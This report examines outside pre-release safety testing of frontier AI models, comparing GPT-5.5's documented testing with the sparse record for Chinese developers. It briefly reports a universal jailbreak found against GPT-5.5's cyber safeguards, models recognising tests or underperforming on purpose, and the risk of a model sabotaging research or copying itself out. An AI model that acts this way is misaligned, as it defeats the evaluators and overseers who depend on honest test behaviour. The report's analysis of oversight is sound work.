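# Outside testing of frontier Chinese AI models, and what limits it

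## What testing a model from outside before release involves

Outside testing of an AI model is testing by people who did not build it and are independent of the company that did. The practice developed around frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A company about to sell such a model has an incentive to find it safe, and it may not employ the virologists or hacking specialists who could judge whether it is. The largest American developers therefore usually let a few outside organisations test a new model in the weeks before release, when the model can still be changed or withheld. This is usually called pre-deployment testing.

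China has the other large group of companies building models close to the frontier, and public records show almost no testing of their models by outsiders before release. American, British and Chinese bodies do test many of these models after release. How much Chinese models are missing depends on what American pre-release testing involves, which is much less than the phrase "independently tested" suggests.

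### Evaluation and audit

A third-party evaluation is a test of the model itself by an organisation that its developer does not control. The evaluator needs only access to the model. An audit is a check of the developer's safety claims and practices, for which the company must share non-public information.

Irregular's cyberattack testing of GPT-5.5 is an example of an evaluation. Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers, ran the model through 11 long attack scenarios named CyScenarioBench. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that came out with it, reports that the model solved seven of the scenarios, up from five for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Irregular needed the model, the tasks and a way of scoring, but it could have done the work without knowing anything about how OpenAI runs its business.

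OpenAI also ran its own cyber tests. It wrote in the same document that it used only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about breaking into web applications, because it had trouble moving the test onto its infrastructure. It reported that GPT-5.5 passed 93% of its simulated network attacks, counting one success in 16 tries as a pass. An auditor would ask for the logs and for answers that prompting the model can't provide. These include which six challenges OpenAI left out, whether anyone had seen scores on them first, whether the model version in the logs matches the one that shipped, and who read the results and decided that the model fell short of "Critical", the company's top category of cyber risk.

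Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for auditing the whole company, including how it uses its models internally, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that tests on public products cannot show whether a developer softened or held back bad results. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that test models, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, makes a similar distinction in milder language. It separates "confirmation", which covers re-running a developer's tests or reviewing their design, from work in which outsiders use their own methods. One of its examples of confirmation is checking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving.

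Audits remain rare even in America. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts convened by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, looked for independent reviews of each developer's own dangerous-capability tests and found no mention of one for any current flagship model. OpenAI came closer with an earlier model, gpt-oss, when it asked outside experts to criticise its method for estimating worst-case misuse and changed the method in response.

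### What each level of access lets a tester find

How much a tester can learn depends mostly on the access the developer gives. The most limited form is ordinary API access, in which the tester uses the model over the internet as a paying customer would, while the model stays on the provider's computers. This shows how the product will respond to the public and how much effort it takes to break its protections, but not why it refuses a request. If the model gives no help with a nerve agent, it may be unable to, it may be able to but decline, or a separate program may have blocked its answer.

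Developers run filters that are separate from the model. OpenAI's filters for cyber requests consist of a fast classifier that detects the topic and a slower model that reads the answer and blocks it if necessary. When the developer turns these filters off for a tester, the tester can see how the model behaves by itself, and so how much of the safety depends on the filters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, but on one test the model itself refused so often that SecureBio could learn little about its ability.

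A helpful-only version of a model answers any request, including harmful ones, so testers can measure what the model is able to do, apart from what it is willing to do. The developer makes this version by changing the final stage of training. The measurement is useful for assessing jailbreaks (wording that gets past a model's refusals), because a jailbreak can only release abilities the model already has. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose or recognises a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, found clear signs of such recognition in 22% of its GPT-5.5 samples, against 17% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. Good behaviour in those samples is weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

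A tester who has the model's weights, its trained parameters, can also retrain it or examine its internal computations. Retraining shows what the model could be made to do by someone who steals the weights, or who downloads them if they are published. OpenAI did this itself for gpt-oss, whose weights it published, and said that few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat the work. It did not retrain GPT-5.5 for dangerous tasks, arguing that helpful-only tests are enough for a model whose weights stay in the company's hands. That is reasonable as long as the weights stay there.

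The last kind of access is to staff and internal records, such as test logs, training data and minutes of the meeting that approved the release. An outsider needs this access to learn whether the company ran the tests it describes and whether anyone overruled the safety team, because the model's weights don't show either. A company can therefore publish its weights and still disclose little about how it decided the model was fit to release, and several Chinese developers are in roughly that position.

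### GPT-5.5, a well-documented case

GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and the *GPT-5.6* system card also has sections on outside testing. But the record for GPT-5.5 is unusually full, because OpenAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey as well as publishing its own account. The institute's panel also gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, and no company scored higher.

Before release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, tested the model's biological and cyber abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its cyber abilities and the safeguards around them. SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research covered biology, cyberattack and deception, respectively, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to jailbreak the model. METR, a research organisation that studies how much models can do without supervision,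 had early access but lacked the capacity for a formal evaluation because it was already running a longer pilot project with OpenAI.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any tester had lasted more than two weeks but no more than three. That answer may be left over from an earlier round, because the printed survey form still has GPT-5 in its heading, although the written answers beside it discuss GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI published the system card on 23 April. Apart from UK AISI, the testers with the deepest access got a helpful-only version, with visible chain of thought for those who needed it and higher usage limits than customers get. UK AISI received more, including prototype safeguards and the unpublished design of the system that monitors users.

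OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline. It also gives them free use of the model for the tests and states that no payment depends on the findings. In the survey, it named CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company. It listed Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio only as having no governance ties, which implies, though OpenAI did not say so, that it has some financial relationship with them. This is a common arrangement, since someone has to fund the work and companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but it means the company under test is funding its testers.

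The terms on publishing are tighter. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts. A tester needs written approval to publish anything learned from a model that is not yet public, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. After release, anyone may test the public model and publish freely. OpenAI decides what its system card includes, although it first asks testers to check its summaries for factual accuracy. Some findings by CAISI and UK AISI are never published, but a good deal of outside testing is. METR published a report on the earlier GPT-5 and noted that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on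 a company network from start to finish.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber question OpenAI supplied, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration fault in the version it sent back prevented UK AISI from confirming the repair. OpenAI therefore released the model without UK AISI having checked the final safeguards. Another two or three weeks might have been enough to check them.

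The outside tests had other gaps. SecureBio tested versions slightly different from the one the public received, and planned to repeat its work on the released model. More seriously, OpenAI told the survey that outside tests finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams in the company were already using the model, so outside testers could not have given a warning in time for that stage. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber ability and wrote in the same survey that internal use at this level is itself a risk to consider, because a model with such skills and a tendency to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company might succeed. The delay is a matter of scheduling more than of principle, since Meta reported that the outside tests of its own model were complete before broad internal use.

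### What the rules ask for

American developers did most of this without being legally required to. The strongest written commitment to outside testing before release is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show they comply with the bloc's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have shown that the model is comparably safe to an existing one or have made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. They must also give evaluators enough time, and access that may include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safety measures. That is more access than OpenAI reported giving for GPT-5.5. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test material without permission.

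California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include how far third-party evaluators took part, but the law does not require developers to use any. New York and Illinois have adopted the same disclosure duty.

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the chamber passed, defines such a developer as a company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company may insist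 on review at its own premises and forbid note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. New York's law required only a single audit, when a developer grows large enough to qualify, according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

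The Illinois audit is an audit in the full sense, with access to non-public records, but it checks whether the company followed the law and its own published safety framework, so a developer with a modest framework could pass every year. It does not require companies to let outsiders test a model before release.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. A White House accord from September asks six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to use independent external audits, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a nonbinding pledge. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from creating new duties on third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State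 AI Laws* (2026) explains that one of the bill's two sponsors proposed in November that stronger state laws should survive. It is therefore unclear whether the Illinois audits will still be in place in 2028.

The Illinois definitions are based on computing power and revenue, not nationality. As written, the bill would require an audit of a Chinese company that passed both thresholds and offered its model in the state, as it would for any other company.

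### The Chinese developers

Three Chinese developers appear in the institute's index: DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, with V4; Alibaba, with Qwen 3.5 Max; and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which has roots in Tsinghua University, with GLM-5. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax are start-ups of similar standing, and the internet companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also build large models. In 2025 DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax published the weights of their leading models. Alibaba published most of the Qwen family but sold its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through an API, and ByteDance also kept its best Doubao models closed. Tencent and Baidu published some models and kept others closed. A developer cannot take back published weights, so unless it offers the model by API first, a tester's findings could change what people download only if they arrive before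 release.

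## How often Chinese models are tested from outside before release

The most direct evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose researchers looked for outside testing at Chinese and American developers in the same way. The July 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June, lists no outside tester for any of the three Chinese flagship models. The institute found no public mention of outside testing before release for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, and Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing for GLM-5.

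Z.ai's entry is stronger evidence than the other two. On 20 April the institute emailed a 35-question survey to the nine companies it grades. Five answered, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply, so their entries mean only that the institute's researchers found nothing in published documents.

The index also leaves out most of the Chinese industry, including Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. The institute warns that it cannot verify what companies tell it. It adds that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about them.

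### The same gap outside China

OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all American-owned, were the only four of the nine companies to name their testers. Meta named eight organisations for its Muse Spark model, including Apollo Research, Irregular and the consultancy Deloitte. Google DeepMind named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro and turned off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. Anthropic named only UK AISI, which tested pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions.

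The other five companies, three Chinese, one French and one American, named no outside testers. Mistral, the French company, has the entry "No public mention" for Mistral Large 3, as DeepSeek does for V4, and received the lowest overall score of the nine companies. The American company, xAI, published a model card for Grok 4.1 that does not specify any outside testing. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not return the survey.

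In the index's July grades, xAI got a D- on risk assessment, the part that includes outside testing, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F. Overall, Z.ai scored 0.88 out of 4.3 and Alibaba 0.87, both above xAI's 0.65, and DeepSeek scored 0.47. These grades only partly support the claim in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI.

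So a company can build large models in a Western country without any public record of outside testing. Still, four of the five American-owned companies name testers and none of the three Chinese ones do, though this national pattern is based on only eight companies.

### Z.ai's two answers

Z.ai had given a different answer half a year earlier, in the Winter 2025 edition, for which the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025. Z.ai said then that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry, had tested GLM-4.6, the company's flagship at the time.

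Z.ai said the work covered "general safety issues". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of its answers, the deepest access it gave was to a helpful-only version or a base model, meaning one that has not yet had the final stage of training. The survey offers these as a single option, so it is unclear which one CAICT used. Z.ai set no limit on the number of queries and kept no record of the tester's inputs or the model's outputs. CAICT could publish after release without asking the company. The outside tests took place before broad internal use.

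Z.ai's stated terms on usage limits, publication and timing are more generous than those OpenAI gave its testers for GPT-5.5. But Z.ai is the only source for its terms, and the institute accepts survey answers without verifying them.

In July 2026, Z.ai answered no when asked whether it had commissioned an independent organisation, with no financial or governance ties to the company, to test GLM-5 before release for the "dangerous capabilities or propensities you prioritized". Companies that answer no skip the follow-up questions, so Z.ai gave no reason.

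Z.ai may have stopped. CAICT may have tested one model and not the next, perhaps because of the release schedule or because neither side asked for a test.

Z.ai may also have done much the same thing both times and read the question more strictly the second time. Between the two editions, the institute revised its questions about outside evaluators to ask about their financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. A respondent thinking about independence might hesitate to list an arm of the ministry that oversees its industry. Z.ai might also not regard a test by a state body as something it had "commissioned", or regard "general safety issues" as dangerous capabilities. The Winter 2025 entry weakens this explanation because it also refers to outside evaluations of cyberattack ability and of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and both would count as dangerous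 on almost any reading.

A third possibility is that the form confused Z.ai about which model to describe. The printed July survey still lists GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's model, although the institute recorded the answer under GLM-5. If Z.ai was answering about GLM-4.6, it contradicted what it had said in the autumn. This seems the least likely explanation, since OpenAI received the same outdated list and wrote about its current model.

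The evidence doesn't show whether Z.ai changed its practice or just interpreted the question differently. Either way, if the Winter 2025 answers are true, an outside Chinese evaluator tested at least one leading Chinese model before release.

An entry in the index depends heavily on whether the company returns the survey. Z.ai's answers were the only source for CAICT's role. If Z.ai had ignored the survey, its entry would probably have looked like DeepSeek's. Something similar happened to xAI. It said in the Winter 2025 survey that unnamed testers had used a helpful-only or base version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but when it skipped the next survey, its entry became "Not specified".

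| Company | Winter 2025 edition | Summer 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1: not mentioned | V4: no public mention |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: not mentioned | Qwen 3.5 Max: no public mention |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: tested by CAICT | GLM-5: none commissioned |
| xAI | Grok 4: tested, testers not named | Grok 4.1: not specified |
| Mistral | not graded | Mistral Large 3: no public mention |
| Meta | Llama 4: not mentioned | Muse Spark: eight testers named |

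A company can change quickly. Meta's entries mentioned no outside testers in the earlier edition and named eight in the later one.

### SemiAnalysis's count of published results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm based in California, published a much broader count. It looked for published safety results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis could match a result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%), and only nine releases (1.1%) had a result available at or before launch.

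According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models. They recorded each model's release date and licence and whether its weights were available, then read the model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a release only if they found a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had trained the model to be safe or had run evaluations did not count. They did not extend a flagship's result to its smaller or later variants.

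The published categories do not add up to the total. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases and results for 31, which leaves 13 unexplained in the press accounts. Those 13 may be models whose developers made only general safety claims, which SemiAnalysis did not count as results, but that is a guess. The timing of six of the 31 results is also unclear. Nine came out at launch, and Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian trade-press account, reports that 16 came out later.

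The median delay for the late results was 42 days and the longest was 349, which is very late to change a release. By then, users could have downloaded and copied an open-weight model many times.

SemiAnalysis looked for any published safety result, including the developer's own, so its count does not measure how many models outsiders tested. Across all nine companies and nearly six years, at most nine releases came with launch documents that reported an outside tester's results. The true number is probably lower because developers usually write about their own tests. A test with no published result would not be counted, and neither would CAICT's work on GLM-4.6, which is public only as a survey answer.

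The 1.1% figure for Chinese disclosure is also lower than it would be if the count covered only major models, because developers often release a model in several sizes and versions. If a company publishes safety results for its flagship and releases eight smaller variants the same day, SemiAnalysis records one disclosure in nine. The sample also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few companies anywhere published such results. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

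A more serious limitation is that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. Leading American companies publish safety documents for some major launches, but they also release small and intermediate models, and nobody has counted those by the same rules. The American percentage would probably be higher, but the study can't establish by how much.

Antipov reports that, of the nine results available at launch, four described behavioural safety and three covered the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattack, biology and loss of control. That finding doesn't depend on how a company counts its variants, since a single flagship with all three kinds of test would have disproved it.

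### Undisclosed, untested, or untested by foreigners

People who cite these figures often confuse three claims: that developers disclosed no outside test, that no outside test took place, and that no foreign organisation did one. The evidence for some of these claims is stronger than for others.

The records support the claim about disclosure well. Two groups, working separately and with different methods, read the documents that Chinese developers publish. The institute found no mention of outside testing for DeepSeek's or Alibaba's flagship models in either edition, and SemiAnalysis found few safety results of any kind.

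The claim that no test took place is much weaker, because Chinese developers do run tests that they don't report in detail. DeepSeek's public description of its models and training, as Arab 48 summarises it, says that the company carries out safety evaluations and attack tests and has internal systems for managing risk, but gives no results for any particular model. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Developers run these tests themselves, so they aren't evidence of outside testing, but they show that a company can do a good deal of testing while publishing little about it.

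Developers also share some of what they learn with the state but not with the public. Z.ai used to keep a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3, a later model than the one in the July index. It said the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. It then took the ledger down, and its website now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that the government controls such channels even when a laboratory wants to disclose. The ledger covered flaws in other people's software, so it is only indirect evidence about tests of the model.

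A test by a Chinese state body could leave even less public evidence. CAICT evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 but anonymised most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers cannot tell from the anonymised results whether CAICT had cleared a particular model for release.

Z.ai said that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test GLM-5 for dangerous capabilities. This is direct evidence that no such test took place, but a regulator could still have tested the model on its own initiative.

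The claim that no foreign organisation tests Chinese models before release is probably true. Neither edition of the index lists a foreign organisation in any Chinese developer's entry, and the only outside tester a Chinese company named was Chinese. Foreign bodies that study Chinese models also have reasons to publish. CAISI has released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security, and it didn't need the developers' permission because anyone can download such models. A confidential arrangement is still possible, as it is for American models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba would have had reason to mention a foreign tester, if only to reassure foreign customers, and neither did.

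### Releases since June 2026

The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026 and SemiAnalysis's sample ends on 15 September, so neither covers the autumn. GLM-5.3 is the model most likely to show a change between those dates. Antipov reports that it came closer than any other model in the sample to a published evaluation of cyber or biological ability. This suggests that Z.ai has begun to disclose more about dangerous capabilities, but the accounts of the model don't mention an outside tester.

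Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 between 4 and 25 October. The work could be mistaken for pre-deployment testing because it began almost two weeks before DeepSeek released the model on 17 October. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, called it an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

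Fangcun said, however, that it used DeepSeek's public API and that the company gave it no funding, free computing or non-public access to the model. The early dates therefore probably reflect tests of older DeepSeek versions, which Fangcun used for comparison. Its evaluation was fully third-party, and more independent of the developer than most testing that American companies pay for. But DeepSeek had no part in it, and Fangcun finished eight days after the model became publicly available.

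## Six explanations for the gap, and who holds them

Observers explain the shortage of early outside testing in six ways. Chinese law, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and the language barrier could each keep foreign testers away, but none of them would stop a Chinese developer from inviting a Chinese tester. People who point to China's own testing institutions, or to the fact that anyone can download an open-weight model, doubt that much testing is missing. Only the sixth explanation, that developers have little reason to pay for outside tests, would account for a lack of both Chinese and foreign testers. Several of these explanations may be true.

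### What might keep foreign testers away

Under Chinese law, a developer that gives a foreign body an unreleased model may be exporting technology. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection on Shanghai's July AI conference, cite press reports that Chinese authorities had met large technology companies about restricting overseas access to their best models, including unreleased ones. By late October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety firm Concordia AI, was explaining new export controls on AI. Neither Graylin nor Concordia attributes the absence of foreign testers to the law, so that link is an inference. It assumes that companies regard early access as an export that needs permission. The explanation would be much weaker if one of them openly gave a foreign tester early API access and was not penalized.

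The rivalry explanation, which assumes that each side expects the other to use test results against it, has advocates in both China and the United States. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them. Dong adds that Chinese safety pledges do little to reassure Washington when no outsider has verified them. On the American side, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety. If rivalry explains the gap, testers from a country outside it, such as Singapore, should get access more easily, but the public record shows no early access for them either.

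The language explanation holds that judging a dangerous answer takes native language and local knowledge, which is more plausible for political content or fraud than for hacking into a computer network. It has only indirect support from officials. The Telegraph India's *US tests Chinese AI models for ideological bias favoring Beijing, memo reveals* quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson describing a Chinese governance system with "distinct national characteristics". If safety means something different in China, a foreign tester might misread answers and judge them by the wrong standards. Competent foreign tests in Chinese would count against this explanation. American officials were already questioning Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 in Chinese and English in 2025.

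### Why some doubt that much is missing

Chinese institutions may already do the testing and publish little of it. Triolo, in his part of the collection by Graylin and colleagues, describes a distributed network of specialised safety and evaluation institutions. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, name CAICT and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as two that evaluate models for risk. This explanation depends on such institutions testing the leading models for dangerous abilities before release. A flagship released without any such test would be evidence against it. Z.ai's statement about GLM-5 suggests that this happened with that model, although the company was asked only about tests it had commissioned.

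Li Xiaojian, who runs Fangcun AI, accepts the premise of the open-weights explanation. Li told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that limited access hampers researchers who study closed models, while open weights give them more room for scrutiny. Taken to its limit, this means that nobody needs to negotiate two weeks of access to a model under a non-disclosure agreement, because anyone can soon download it, retrain it and publish the results. Li does not go that far and wants more independent evaluation. The argument holds only if findings made after release can still do good. If it is right, China's closed models should also get more early testing than its open ones, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists no outside tester for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is available only through an API.

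### Weak incentives

The incentive explanation is that nobody in China rewards a company for outside testing, which takes money, staff time and days from the release schedule. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Dong's economic explanation is that spending on safety is "a compliance cost of doubtful value" until third parties can replicate safety tests. The problem is circular because companies won't pay for tests whose value nobody can demonstrate, and few testers can build a reputation without that work.

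China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* argues more broadly that the economic goals of companies and provincial governments often override safety in practice. Its examples come mostly from other fields, such as a self-driving car company whose test vehicle ran over two pedestrians, so they provide little evidence about how a language-model developer plans a release.

One explanation assumes that a developer pays for an outside test only when a regulator, customer or investor makes it worthwhile. This explanation would be wrong if a Chinese developer, without pressure from any of these groups, paid an independent body to look for dangerous abilities before release and let it publish its findings.

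The evidence on regulation is the strongest. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of June 2026, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed frontier risks or set out how to assess them. Chinese law does require companies to register algorithms, carry out security assessments before launch, label generated content and record where training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. A manager with a limited budget will therefore spend it on tests that can get the product suspended if it fails them.

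Local rules and drafts add little. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications but does not specify the risks. The institute notes that the regulation does not apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A draft Shanghai standard lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities that should cause concern, but its detailed testing requirement covers only help with cyberattacks.

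The absence of a rule can't be the whole explanation, because American companies also began outside testing without one. But the U.S. government does ask them for access. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 also encourages developers of the models with the strongest cyber abilities to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Both arrangements are voluntary, and xAI's thin record shows that an agreement does not guarantee a published test. The same analysis finds that the Chinese government has no evaluator with clear authority over frontier risk, so a Chinese company that skips such a test may not be refusing a request.

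#### Speed, chips and staff

Chinese developers release models quickly. Z.ai's flagship was GLM-4.6 in November 2025, GLM-5 by the following June, and GLM-5.3 by September. Two or three weeks of outside testing would take up a noticeable part of each release cycle. But OpenAI also releases several models a year and makes time for outside testing, so speed alone explains little of the gap.

Developers may differ more in how much a delay hurts them than in how quickly they release models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, which helps them find investors and staff. Start-ups also have too few chips to serve many users while training the next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the current one. These benefits begin on publication, so two weeks with a tester beforehand postpones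 them, and adds to them only if investors or users care about the result.

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions harm safety because they leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. The same people want the restrictions lifted, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution. Testing does take computing power, and the developer usually has to supply it when the model is still on its own machines. But a single outside tester probably needs little compared with a training run, so scarce chips better explain thin internal testing than the absence of outside testers.

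Z.ai is the only Chinese developer that has described its safety staff to the Future of Life Institute. It listed one team, the Safety Center, with "10+" technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters. It named no team for longer-term research. Outside testing also requires company staff to prepare a helpful-only version of the model, keep it running for the testers and repair the weaknesses they find.

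Z.ai also told the institute that it had published no safety framework, the document in which a developer commits to act on certain test results. Without one, the company had not publicly promised to act on even an alarming result. Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing fast and many uncertainties remained.

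#### Finding a tester and trusting it

Evaluators are scarce everywhere, as METR's lack of capacity for GPT-5.5 showed, and they seem scarcer in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues. In June 2025, the same three researchers wrote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it did not appear to have the structure for independent tests of frontier models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Fangcun do test models, so a shortage of evaluators would slow a willing developer but not stop it.

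A developer might also fear that an early tester would leak the results, or reveal a product's strengths to a competitor before launch. This is the weakest part of the case. American companies manage the risk with non-disclosure agreements. A Chinese company could ask a Chinese tester to sign one, though it would struggle to enforce one against a foreign government body. The terms Z.ai said it gave CAICT don't suggest it was very worried about this.

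Developers have said little about outside testing. Those who spoke to Graylin and colleagues said they follow government rules and already find them burdensome. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments that closely resembled the pledges developers had made at the Seoul AI summit that year. Elmgren and colleagues wrote ten months later that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Companies can break such commitments without being fined, so the commitments give them little reason to hire outside testers.

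#### ByteDance's new department

The most substantial recent evidence against the incentive explanation comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, set up a separate department for model alignment and preparedness. The department's head reports directly to the head of Seed, according to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The department's remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Seed promised to work more closely with outside research institutions and third-party evaluators. Until then, Chinese developers had mostly handled alignment as part of company-wide compliance, and Seed was reportedly the first of the country's frontier laboratories to give it its own department.

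Seed also promised recruits that the team would have computing power comparable to that of the groups building its frontier models, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The first round of hiring is for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. No Chinese rule on frontier risk required any of this.

The new department weakens the claim that Chinese developers see no value in safety work beyond compliance, but it is not yet outside testing. Seed has not named an evaluator or said whether evaluators would see a model before release. Its stated motive also fits the incentive explanation. *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, in IT Masters Mag, quotes a recruitment post in which Seed wrote that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. That is a commercial argument about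 AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Customers will not trust agents with important work if they disobey instructions. The incentives may therefore be changing, particularly as Chinese laboratories earn more of their revenue abroad.

ByteDance had already created another department with "safety" in its name in August, and the two are easy to confuse. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a global data team and mainly collects, generates, cleans and checks training data, so its creation is not evidence of a new interest in catastrophic risk.

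Z.ai's use of CAICT in 2025 is a more direct counterexample, since no rule on frontier risk required it. But a company may have good reasons to please the ministry behind CAICT. Mistral and xAI, which name no outside testers either, show that a developer can skip outside testing without facing pressures specific to China.

### Where the explanations part

If Chinese law forbids early access for foreigners, stronger incentives could bring in only Chinese testers. If the law merely makes it slow and uncertain, a company with enough to gain could apply for permission. Companies may not know which is true. In July, while the press was reporting plans for tighter export controls, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights.

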